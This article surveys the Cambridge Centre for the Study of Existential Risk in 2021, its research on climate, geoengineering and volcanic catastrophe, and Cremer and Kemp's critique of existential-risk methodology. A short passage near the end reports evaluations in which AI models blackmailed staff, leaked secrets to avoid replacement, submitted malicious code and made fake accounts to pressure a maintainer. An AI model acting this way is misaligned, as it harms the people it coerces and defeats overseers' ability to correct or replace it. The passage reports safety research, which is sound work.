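# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2021: Climate, Volcanoes and the Dispute over Method

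## The Centre and its field at the start of 2021

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies threats of human extinction and civilisational collapse. The philosopher Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012. In 2021 its researchers published work on climate and volcanic catastrophe. That December, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and CSER's Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* that the founding approach of existential risk research was too flawed and too risky to rely on.

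### People and money

The idea for the Centre came out of a conversation between Price and Tallinn in the back of a Copenhagen cab. At a panel that CSER (2021) wrote up for its tenth anniversary, Tallinn recalled that the three founders had wanted different things: strong links to the UK government, more impact for the topic in the world, and in-depth academic research. The Centre tried to do all three, and it started slowly. Its first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. The same page lists four research areas: biological risks, environmental risks, risks from artificial intelligence, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. In a spring 2022 talk on the Centre's work, CSER researcher Matthijs Maas described the fourth area more broadly, as "meta" work on how to study existential risk and on its ethics. He counted 28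 people at the Centre by then.

Catherine Rhodes, who works on the international governance of biotechnology, was Executive Director from 2019 to 2021, according to her profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. By December 2021 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, previously Co-Director and head of the AI group, held the post. The economist Partha Dasgupta chaired the management committee.

Charities and private donors paid for much of the work. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* lists a grant of $2,744,668 for the three years from October 2015. Its *A Science of Global Risk* lists a second grant, under Rees, from December 2019 to November 2022. The Centre also had a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust for 2019 to 2024, with matching money from philanthropists. The donors thanked in CSER's *Fundraising Success* include the Grantham Foundation for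 the Protection of the Environment, the Blavatnik Family Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

These sums were modest beside those from the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. That movement seeks to do the most good with given resources. Cremer and Kemp searched the foundation's grants database on 1 December 2021 and counted over $37 million for work on global catastrophic risks, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million for risks from AI, though not all of the AI money concerned existential risk. The total is about 120 times CSER's first Templeton grant. Open Philanthropy is not among the donors that CSER thanked by name.

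### What counts as an existential risk

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk". His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) applied it to any risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom excludes a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade because, horrible as both would be, humanity could eventually recover. Civilisation stagnating for ever could qualify, even if nobody died early.

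Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, shortened the definition in *The Precipice* (2020) to "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long term potential", as quoted in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office. Bostrom's definition treats extinction and lost potential as separate conditions, while Ord's includes extinction as the plainest way of destroying potential. The definitions also differ on whose future is at stake. If humans died out and another intelligent species took their place and flourished, that would be an existential catastrophe on a literal reading of Ord's wording, but not necessarily on Bostrom's. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves responds to the same difficulty by considering whether to replace "human species" with intelligent and sentient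 life on Earth. Greaves then points out that "on Earth" is wrong too, because people who had settled other planets and lived equally well there would have lost nothing that matters.

Both definitions leave open what the potential is for, and any answer involves ethics. One of Bostrom's categories of existential disaster, the "crunch", is a future in which human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity". Only someone who values that development will see its loss as a catastrophe. Transhumanism is the view that exploring ways of living beyond present human biology is valuable.

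Other ideas concern how bad extinction would be. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance that all eight billion people now alive will die amounts to eight million expected deaths. Total utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the greatest total well-being, counts everyone who will ever live. If 800 billion more people would otherwise be born, the same chance adds an expected loss of 800 million future lives. Longtermism gives great moral weight to improving the far future, and strong longtermism holds that, in some situations, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on it. People can worry about extinction without accepting all of these ideas, since eight million expected deaths among the living are reason enough. The views about future people matter when deciding how to divide money and attention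 between extinction and other causes.

Global catastrophic risk is the wider category, covering very large loss of life or disruption worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. Researchers have set the threshold at ten million deaths, at 10% of the world's population and, in a 2022 proposal by Kemp and others, at 25%. Sundaram and Mani call the first two figures arbitrary, and the choice of threshold affects which events count. On the highest estimate, the 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 100 million people, or 5.4% of the world's population at the time. That meets the ten-million threshold but neither of the other two.

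In January 2021, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues quoted a later version of Bostrom's definition in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which they submitted to a House of Lords committee on CSER's behalf. Their colleague Kemp criticised the definition that December.

### Two ways of assessing risk

One way to study these risks is to list the hazards and estimate a probability for each. The best-known attempt is Ord's *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 6, with about 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made risks. Ord attached "significant uncertainties" to the figures. Sundaram and Mani report that critics objected that the figures are subjective and do not take adequate account of the evidence, including evidence in the book itself. Still, funders can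 use such a list to compare very different threats on one scale, and expected-value reasoning requires such numbers.

In the Lords submission, Avin and colleagues instead called a focus on individual hazards "dangerously simplistic", because the danger from a hazard depends on the society it strikes. They gave the example of an earthquake, which threatens a country only if it can make buildings and infrastructure there fail.

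That example comes from disaster studies by way of three researchers at the University of Copenhagen. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper they first presented at CSER's 2016 conference, wrote existential risk as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Hazard is the external source of peril. Vulnerability is a weakness within human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to it. Liu and colleagues sum up the difference by calling the hazard the thing that kills people and the vulnerability the way they come to die of it. Exposure measures how much of the vulnerable system lies in the hazard's way. Climate-risk researchers have added a fourth determinant of risk, response, which is what people do about the danger, including the harm they may do in trying to reduce it.

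An invented example shows how the two approaches can rank the same threats differently. Suppose a comet big enough to kill everyone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking this century, and a disease of one staple grain has a 1 in 10 chance of ruining two harvests running. No crop disease can kill everyone directly, so a planner who ranks hazards by their direct power to end civilisation puts the comet first and may leave the disease out. A second planner also considers what could happen after the harvests fail. There is a 1 in 2 chance that the disease reaches every region that grows the grain (exposure), then a 1 in 4 chance that food stocks run out (vulnerability), then a 1 in 5 chance that governments turn to export bans and war, and civilisation never recovers (response). Multiplying the probabilities, 1/10 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/5, gives 1 in 400, which ranks the disease well above the comet.

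The first planner could also have reached 1 in 400 by asking how likely the disease is to end in collapse by any route, so the two approaches are logically compatible. They differ in what they lead people to look for, and the second also suggests where to act, for instance on food stocks. But the fractions in the second approach may also be guesses, and splitting one guess into four does not add evidence.

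Researchers at the Centre thought in both ways. At the anniversary panel, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that "how could climate change kill everyone" was the wrong question, and that researchers should study how warming interacts with other risks and makes the world less safe. Rees wanted more attention to "tail scenarios", which were perhaps less than 5% likely but possibly twenty times worse. This is expected-value reasoning, in which a 5% chance of a harm twenty times as large counts as much as the certainty of the smaller harm.

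### The Centre's earlier work on method

Liu and colleagues did most of their work on vulnerability, which they sorted by its origin. Some is part of existing, such as the human need for a steady supply of food. Some comes from omission (no asteroid defence), some from negligence (worldwide reliance on a few uniform crops), and some is intentional, as when nuclear states keep forces ready to launch on warning and accept a risk of accident for the sake of deterrence. The origin matters because law and policy can do little about the first kind and much more about the rest. They also worried that a neat technical fix for one hazard would give politicians an excuse to stop there. They made an exception for hazards so enormous that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable, and the comet in the invented example is close to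 that case.

The Centre's own framework focuses more on mechanisms. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024; first appeared in 2018) breaks each scenario into three parts: a critical system that fails, a way for the failure to spread worldwide, and a failure to prevent or limit the first two. In an asteroid scenario, people lack the means to deflect the asteroid, dust from the impact spreads through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight wrecks the food system.

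Avin and colleagues then mapped eight scenarios by system and means of spread. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars are unrelated events, but all three could block sunlight and starve people. A way of producing food with little sunlight would help in each case, but someone assessing each hazard separately could easily undervalue it. They cautioned that an intervention that helps against several risks is not automatically a priority, because probability, cost and effectiveness also matter.

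That leads back to the numbers. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a study first published in 2020, reviewed 67 probability claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. They rated ten methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. Five of the ten show the pattern:

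| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | Low/Medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple models extrapolating from past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Surveys that average expert opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

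Their main finding was that no single method is best, and all ten scored low on at least one criterion. The ratings are informal, but they clearly show that the methods a small team can easily use tend to be weak. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI, the risk that many in the field rank highest. Calculated estimates could also disagree. Two analyses of the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic used the same simple model, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

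More embarrassingly, Beard and colleagues found researchers still repeating poorly made estimates when sounder ones existed. As a remedy they favoured structured elicitation such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, and revise. They argued that the field still needed numbers to set priorities and trade one risk off against another. The Centre thus had a published critique of the field's estimates, one that called for improving them, more than a year before *Democratising Risk*.

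### What the Centre published in 2021

Climate and volcanoes were a small part of CSER's work in 2021. Two activity reports cover most of the year. CSER (2022) lists twelve papers for May to September, and the next report lists ten for September to December. If no paper appears in both lists, that makes 22. Eight concern AI. Three deal with climate or volcanoes: one on global catastrophic volcanic risk, one on how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change treats higher levels of warming, and one on geoengineering. The rest cover subjects including future foods, animal-borne disease and population ethics. The reports do not cover the early months, though, and CSER's *Media coverage* page has an item dated 4 March on climate change's contribution to global catastrophic risk.

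Much of the AI work was about governance. Maas describes a proposal by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark for governments to build their own systems for monitoring AI development, so they can anticipate its effects. Maas's paper argued that regulators should organise their response around AI's effects on society instead of splitting it among existing branches of law. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined 14 forms of cooperation between AI companies and how to structure them without breaching competition law. Cremer, one of the field's critics, had already collaborated with the Centre by working with Whittlestone on early warning signs of major advances in AI.

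CSER also counted five policy reports in each period, among them a study with the World Health Organization of research that could be used for harm as well as good. In September, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) advised the Cabinet Office on a national resilience strategy in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*. On the effect of such advice, Maas noted that the UK's AI strategy mentioned the risk of advanced AI with the wrong aims, but conceded that it is difficult to trace a policy change to any one group's work.

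## New research in 2021 on climate and volcanic catastrophe

In 2021, CSER researchers wrote or co-wrote four papers on climate or volcanoes. One measures how rarely scientists discuss high levels of warming. The other three examine both the size of a hazard and how its effects spread through fragile systems such as farming, trade and politics.

### How warming could become a catastrophe

In *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Beard, Holt and colleagues (2021) began by acknowledging that many people were calling climate change a threat to humanity, but nobody had a clear and credible account of how it would cause a global catastrophe. Nuclear war had been in the same position until 1983, when the astronomer Carl Sagan described how smoke and dust could bring on a nuclear winter. Beard, Holt and colleagues wanted climate researchers to do the same by first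 describing a possible catastrophe, then working backwards to the conditions that could produce it.

Earlier studies had mostly looked at direct effects such as heat stress, which becomes serious for some regions after about 7°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, and for most of the world's population after 11°C. People can adapt to a great deal of change below those levels, but they may fail if it demands more coordination than they can manage or undermines their efforts.

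The framework for finding such cases has three steps. An assessor starts with the whole Earth system instead of average temperature alone, using "planetary boundaries", nine limits on processes such as climate change, biodiversity loss and nitrogen flows. Next, the assessor applies the schemes of Avin, Liu and their colleagues to work out which systems could fail and where people are vulnerable. Finally, the assessor asks why governments might not prevent this. Slow-moving problems are easy to put off, and some companies profit from making them worse.

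"Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk" uses a "global systems death spiral" as its worked example. Warming damages ecosystems, so farms lose pollinators and fertile soil. Food shortages then contribute to conflict and state failure. Failing states stop protecting land and wildlife, which damages ecosystems further, and each cycle leaves people with fewer resources to recover.

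The evidence for the links is uneven. Studies of climate and violence give mixed results, with larger effects on small-scale violence than on wars between states. As far as the team knew, nobody had rigorously assessed whether warming makes nuclear war more likely. They cited a 2004 estimate that climate change could commit 15–37% of species to extinction by mid-century. They also cited an international biodiversity assessment with much lower figures, which put 5% of species at risk of extinction from climate change at 2°C of warming and 16% at 4.3°C. The spiral is plausible, but the paper does not show how strong it is.

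### How often scientists discuss high warming

*Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021), which Kemp co-wrote, used text mining to check whether scientists study the higher temperatures at which catastrophe may be most likely. It counted every temperature written in the form "X°C" in the fifth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and in the IPCC's special reports up to 2020. It then compared the counts with a published estimate of how likely each level of warming is at a given concentration of carbon dioxide.

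Many scenarios exceed 700 parts per million by 2100. At that concentration, warming of 3°C or more has about a two-thirds probability, but it accounted for just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6°C or more has a 10% probability and accounted for less than 1%. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C.

The method is crude, as Jehn and colleagues acknowledged. Many of the temperatures it counts do not refer to global warming. The IPCC's volume on impacts mentions 8°C three times, and one of those mentions concerns the temperature that suits salmon. Such false hits make high warming look better covered than it is. A more serious problem is that the result depends on which concentration is chosen. Governments' stated policies pointed to about 550 ppm, and at that level coverage and probability overlap once the special report on 1.5°C, which governments had requested, is excluded. The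 mismatch between coverage and probability is therefore large if emissions stay high, but much smaller if governments carry out their stated policies.

A follow-up by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, found that the shift began with the fifth assessment report.

### Termination shock

Responses to warming may also create new dangers. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming*, examined stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of solar geoengineering in which aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. About half of the particles are gone after eight months, so spraying must continue for as long as greenhouse gas concentrations stay high. If it stops, the warming that the particles masked arrives within several years, which is known as termination shock.

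If a programme stopped suddenly, the severity of the resulting "termination shock" would depend on how much warming the particles had been masking. One definition sets the threshold at 0.3°C of warming per decade, which would occur only if the programme had been masking about 0.6°C or more. Operators could also restart the system within several months without harm. Tang and Kemp therefore worried most about a second disaster that prevented a restart. A nuclear war, for instance, could destroy the aircraft and airfields while its soot cooled the planet. Survivors would face a nuclear winter, then rapid warming once the soot cleared.

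Critics of the idea reply that countries would have every reason to resume spraying and could afford to do so even after an economic loss of 75%. Tang and Kemp thought that this expected too much of governments. They pointed to COVID-19 vaccines, whose production stayed far too low even though three billion extra doses would have brought benefits of $17.4 trillion for at most $120 billion.

Tang and Kemp also thought that critics underrated the chance of a large enough shock. In one model, the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.9% a year. At that rate, the cumulative risk over 50 years would be about 36%. Such estimates are few and vary widely, but a longer programme is more likely to coincide with a shock. Tang and Kemp conceded that only a global calamity combined with heavy use of aerosols would produce the worst outcome, and that a small, well-coordinated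 programme would carry negligible risk. They did not claim to know whether geoengineering is worse than warming.

### *Climate Endgame* and its critics

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, built on both the text mining and the geoengineering paper, and turned them into a research agenda with four parts:

- how extreme the climate could become in the long run, including changes that could contribute to mass extinction
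- how warming could cause mass death and illness, through famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease
- how fragile societies are, and how their responses could make matters worse
- how to combine all this with other global dangers in an "integrated catastrophe assessment"

They asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change. They also found the usual definition of existential risk too ambiguous and used thresholds for deaths instead.

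The paper's best-known figure concerns heat. About 30 million people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. By around 2070 the number could be 2 billion. Kemp and colleagues overlaid a map of those places on an index of state fragility, and marked the capitals of nuclear powers and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The hot regions overlap strikingly with fragile states, though the index measures fragility in 2021 and the heat is projected for about 50 years later.

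The 2 billion figure also depends on the SSP3-7.0 scenario, which has medium-high emissions and fast population growth. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) objected that this scenario assumes a coal-heavy world with no climate policy. They considered a lower pathway more plausible, with warming of 2.1 to 3.5°C by 2100 and economic damage of roughly 2 to 15% of world output. They noted that even in a pessimistic economic scenario, income per person more than doubles in most countries by 2100.

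Burgess and colleagues agreed that scientists should study catastrophes but disputed that scientists neglect them. The highest emissions scenarios, which few experts now consider plausible, make up about half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent volumes on impacts. This is also a good objection to the text mining, because a study can describe a very hot world by its scenario name without writing "5°C". They also warned that predictions of doom have done harm before. Fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries.

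In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) accepted that such high emissions "appear unlikely", but argued that the same temperatures could still occur if the Earth responds more strongly than expected or if emissions continue for longer. A scenario is only an emissions pathway, so a study can use the highest one without considering famine or war.

Kemp and colleagues added that catastrophe does not require high warming. Risk depends on at least five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and what people do about it. If each layer has a 1% chance of a catastrophic outcome, the chance of catastrophe in at least one is about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%). But the 1% is an assumption, and so is the idea that one bad layer is enough. If all five had to go wrong together and were independent, the same 1% would give a chance of 1 in 10 billion.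 The layers affect one another, as Kemp and colleagues said, so neither figure is a good estimate of the real risk.

### Is climate change an existential risk?

In 2018 the philosopher John Halstead put the chance of an environmental catastrophe from climate change at arguably around 1%, and he thought fears of termination shock were overstated. When the paper by Beard, Holt and colleagues came out, he challenged its account of food. Studies put the losses for major crops at up to about 20% with 5°C of warming, but forecasts have yields rising by 25 to 150% by 2050 as farming improves. Phosphate reserves should last for centuries. Agriculture is about 4% of the world economy, so societies short of water could afford to spend more on water supply. Halstead thought poor farming countries could suffer terribly, but he could not see how the global food system would collapse. He has also called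 it a stretch to treat climate change as an important cause of conflict between the United States and China.

Beard's team answered that researchers should ask how a threat affects critical systems and makes people more vulnerable to other shocks, instead of asking whether the threat is itself a catastrophe.

The answer has some force, because Halstead's figures are averages and a food system can fail in one bad year even while average yields are rising. In a study that *Climate Endgame* cites, the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production in the four largest maize regions rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. But a maize shortage is far less severe than the end of civilisation. And even if Halstead's question is the wrong one, someone dividing money between climate change and pandemics still needs to know how much the total risk would fall if warming stopped. This is the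 same question with indirect effects included, and nobody has a well-supported number for it.

### Moderate eruptions in bad places

Volcanologists rank eruptions on the volcanic explosivity index (VEI), which runs from 0 to 8 and depends mainly on the volume of ash and rock thrown out. At the upper levels, each step up means roughly ten times as much material. A VEI 4 eruption produces at least 0.1 cubic kilometres, and a VEI 7 at least 100.

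People concerned with global catastrophe have mostly studied eruptions that measure 7 or 8 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI). When Tambora in Indonesia erupted in 1815 (VEI 7), it sent so much sulphur into the stratosphere that the world cooled and crops failed across Europe. In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021) argued that size is no longer a sufficient guide to the risk, because shipping lanes, air routes and submarine cables are now concentrated near volcanoes that produce eruptions of VEI 3 to 6. They identified seven of these places, which they called "pinch points".

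| Pinch point | Volcanoes | What lies nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese | Tatun group | Makers of over 90% of the most advanced chips; Port of Taipei |
| Chinese–Korean | Mount Paektu | Air routes from Seoul to Tokyo and Osaka; shipping |
| Luzon | Pinatubo, Taal, Mayon and others | At least 17 submarine cables; a major strait |
| Malay | Sinabung, Toba, Merapi | Strait of Malacca, with 40% of world trade |
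| Mediterranean | Santorini, Vesuvius, Campi Flegrei | Suez Canal, ports, cables |
| North Atlantic | Katla, Hekla, Grímsvötn | Flights between London and New York |
| Pacific Northwest | Rainier, Glacier Peak, Baker | Seattle's airports and seaports |

An undersea eruption in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, could set off a landslide that cuts the cables linking China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Banks and exchanges could lose their connections, disrupting financial markets elsewhere. In 2006 an earthquake cut nine cables there in the same way. Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communications capacity, and 11 ships took 49 days to finish the repairs. An eruption could be worse, since ash and tsunamis could close the strait to cargo ships, and perhaps to repair ships too.

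The paper's main example is Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, a VEI 4 eruption that closed European airspace in 2010 and cost the world economy $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines, a VEI 6, was 100 times larger but cost about $740 million in 2021 money. Mani, Tzachor and Cole added in a 2022 abstract, *Lower magnitude volcanic eruptions as Global Catastrophic Risk*, that the airspace closure disrupted just-in-time supply chains around the world.

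The 2010 Eyjafjallajökull eruption is good evidence that location can matter more than size, but weak evidence of catastrophic risk. World output that year was around $66 trillion, so the loss came to less than a hundredth of 1%. *Climate Endgame* reserves "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of a quarter of the world's people together with severe disruption of critical systems, and the eruption was far from causing either. Mani and colleagues used a much looser definition, damage to human welfare on a global scale, which an ordinary recession could meet.

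Mani and colleagues also cite larger figures, from models in which a VEI 6 eruption costs the world $2.51 trillion over five years if it happens at Merapi and $7.63 trillion if it happens at Mount Rainier. Even the second figure is less than 2% of world output over five years. Both eruptions are also at the very top of the range, so the figures are of little use for estimating losses from eruptions of VEI 3 to 5. The disruption would lead to catastrophe only if it set off something else, such as a war or a breakdown in food supply. Mani and colleagues traced the early steps in such a sequence but did not estimate how likely the later ones are.

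In CSER's announcement of the paper, Mani nevertheless called moderate eruptions a more probable route to catastrophe than "colossal eruptions destroying the world". They are certainly more frequent, but whether they are the more probable route depends on how often a moderate eruption leads to something far worse, and there is no good estimate of that. The practical advice is sounder, because although nobody can prevent a super-eruption, governments and companies can find out which systems depend on a single strait or airport and build alternatives.

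### Preparing for the largest eruptions

In *Nature* in 2022, Mani and the volcanologist Michael Cassidy argued that the world was badly unprepared for colossal eruptions. They put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption this century at about 1 in 6 (magnitude is a scale close to the VEI). They noted that governments spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on defence against asteroids, which are much less likely to cause a disaster on that scale.

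*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, a review of several extreme risks, cites an estimate that a global volcano monitoring system would cost $370 million a year and bring benefits worth at least ten times as much. Monitoring would allow time to evacuate people and build up food stocks, but it would not stop the cooling, and some of the most dangerous volcanoes may still be unidentified.

According to the same review, a magnitude 7 eruption would have globally catastrophic effects through the climate and food supply. By the stricter definitions this is also uncertain, since Tambora, an eruption of that magnitude, killed far less than a tenth of humanity. But such an eruption could cause mass death much more directly than disruption to transport could, because reduced sunlight would shrink harvests everywhere at once, and rerouting ships or aircraft would not fix that.

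### Where the research stood in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the two groups of researchers were working together. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025, with Kemp and Mani as co-authors) aimed to connect research on how risks build up within systems with research on worst cases.

Climate change has stayed on lists of global risks more consistently than volcanoes have. The Global Challenges Foundation's annual report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, includes it as one of five risks, along with biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, military AI and asteroids, but does not include volcanoes.

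In November 2026 the journal *One Earth* published a horizon scan, in which experts look for emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophic risk. Cremades (2026), one of the researchers behind it, counts six of the top 15 issues as centred on climate change. Cascading failures of the food system came third, displacement of people by climate change fourth, and the uncertain future of the ocean's carbon uptake fifth. Termination shock came fifteenth. No issue on the list mentions volcanoes, but the eleventh, the collapse of trade networks after the destruction of key hubs, resembles the pinch-point argument. The ranking favours neglected problems, so it does not measure which dangers are greatest. The scan's threshold is either the death of a quarter of humanity or severe disruption of vital systems, whereas *Climate Endgame* required both.

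In *No Place to Hide*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), including Kemp, Cassidy and Mani, reviewed 152 documents to assess which parts of the world could best withstand various catastrophes. They grouped major eruptions with nuclear war and asteroid impacts as events that could reduce sunlight. Australia was resilient to the widest range of scenarios, but no country was safe from all of them. The review's list of possible causes of a global loss of infrastructure includes electromagnetic pulses, solar storms, cyberattacks and very deadly pandemics, but not moderate eruptions.

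## The argument of "Democratising Risk"

Cremer and Kemp posted the paper online on 28 December 2021. They thought the study of extinction was vital but objected to the framework most of the field used, which they called the techno-utopian approach. They traced it to three beliefs: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Together these imply that a technologically advanced future could hold enormous value, that losing it would be an existential catastrophe, and that people have an overwhelming duty to prevent the loss. Cremer and Kemp kept all their main claims when they turned the paper into a book chapter in 2024. Some of the best objections came from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where Cremer presented the paper.

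### A dominant and unusual view

"Democratising Risk" relies partly on a citation count to show that the approach dominates the field. On 10 May 2021, Cremer and Kemp found 1,046 citations on Google Scholar for Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 combined. The 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues, which splits risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure, had 24. They called the comparison imperfect, and it does exaggerate the gap. Bostrom's two papers had been out for about 27 years between them, and Liu's for three. Bostrom's therefore received roughly 39 citations per paper per year and Liu's 8, a factor of five instead of 44. Citing a paper also doesn't imply agreeing with it, as "Democratising Risk" itself cites both of Bostrom's.

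Several of the field's best-known books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*, are better evidence because they share much of the vision. But Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an "ideal type", like capitalism, so no single author has to match it. This is a reasonable way to discuss a school of thought, but it makes it hard to say who belongs.

People can also reach many of the same priorities without the three beliefs. One forum commenter imagined someone who wants a population of eight billion biologically ordinary people to continue on Earth for 100,000 years, and who gives future people 1% of the weight of present ones. If each person lives for 80 years, that makes 10 trillion future people, who count for as much as 100 billion present ones. That is more than twelve times the present population, so this person would give preventing extinction a very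 high priority.

The three beliefs matter more for stagnation. If people lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress, Bostrom's definition would class this as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction in a nuclear war. This doesn't imply that the two outcomes are equally bad, but few people outside the field would probably call the first a catastrophe.

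The survey evidence is weaker. Cremer and Kemp note that only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The figure matches a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, in which 25.9% favoured deontology (ethics based on duties) and 18.2% virtue ethics, so by this test every major moral theory is unrepresentative. Philosophers are also a poor guide to what everyone else thinks. Another survey, of 760 members of a transhumanist association in 2007, found that 90% were men, but it didn't measure how many people would accept the association's ideas, which Cremer and Kemp concede nobody knows.

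"Democratising Risk" also concedes that an unpopular view may be true. It argues that because nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is dangerous to let a small, well-funded group rely on just one when the decisions affect everybody. This argument would hold even if the survey figures were quite different.

### Values hidden in definitions

Bostrom's definitions are at least openly transhumanist, which makes them easy to reject. Ord leaves humanity's "potential" undefined. He wants people to first reduce existential risk to a very low level, which he calls existential security, and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what future to aim for. Cremer and Kemp object that this order is wrong, because nobody can tell whether existential risk is low without knowing what would count as an existential catastrophe, and that depends on the potential that the Long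 Reflection is supposed to define.

Ord answers that potential means the whole set of possible futures, so people can protect it by keeping options open. This works well for an asteroid strike, which would remove almost every option that anyone values, but less well when protecting one option closes another. Suppose governments were considering a permanent ban on genetic enhancement. A transhumanist would think the ban destroyed much of humanity's potential, while someone who fears rule by a genetic elite would think it protected that potential. Governments would have to take a side before the Long Reflection began. A temporary ban would avoid the problem, though, so the objection applies mainly to decisions that are hard to reverse.

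Cremer and Kemp also ask why Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, when people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not mind it. A forum commenter replied that a future in which 48.6% of infants and children die is abhorrent. This is a good reply, because people with very different ideas of a good society object to children dying. They may agree on much more than the badness of extinction.

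The definitions are also vague. They don't specify how much potential must be lost, how permanent the loss must be, or how likely it has to be before the danger counts. Two assessors with the same evidence could therefore give different answers and have no way to settle the matter. Cremer and Kemp's solution is to divide the subject into four:

- extinction ethics, on how good or bad human extinction would be according to different moral views
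- existential ethics, on how good or bad different forms of society would be, now and in the far future
- catastrophic risk, on what contributes to global catastrophes and how likely they are
- extinction risk, on what contributes to human extinction, including global catastrophes, and how likely it is

A volcanologist could then estimate the chance of a catastrophe without having a view on space settlement, and journalists might stop reporting Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction. But the split doesn't remove values from the scientific half. Someone still has to decide whether a catastrophe means the death of 10% or 25% of humanity, and a funder has to decide how much worse extinction would be than either. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly value-laden, and they want researchers to state their assumptions openly.

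### Hazards, and the case of AI

Like Avin and colleagues before them, Cremer and Kemp complain that the field concentrates on individual hazards. Their examples of what this can miss include moderate eruptions and termination shock. They add that asking which hazard could kill everyone favours the dangers people know least about. It is easier to tell a complete story of extinction by a machine nobody has built than by climate change, for which there are data. They warn that a field that works like this "will end up writing science fiction".

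AI is Cremer and Kemp's main example. Ord had called the case for AI risk the most speculative of any major risk in his book, and they judged that the story of how AI could cause extinction was "far from complete". Their paper appeared in December 2021, eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers have since observed some of what was then speculation. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies and found that some would blackmail staff or leak secrets to avoid being replaced or to pursue a goal. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and reported no harm.

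It is no longer speculative to claim that an AI system might deceive people and attack computers in pursuit of a goal, but the claim that this could kill everyone still relies on inference. That reliance is a weaker criticism than it may appear, because direct evidence of extinction would always come too late.

### Expected value and 10⁵⁴ future lives

Cremer and Kemp quote a calculation by Bostrom to show what expected-value reasoning can lead to. If there is a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will come to exist, he argues, reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives.

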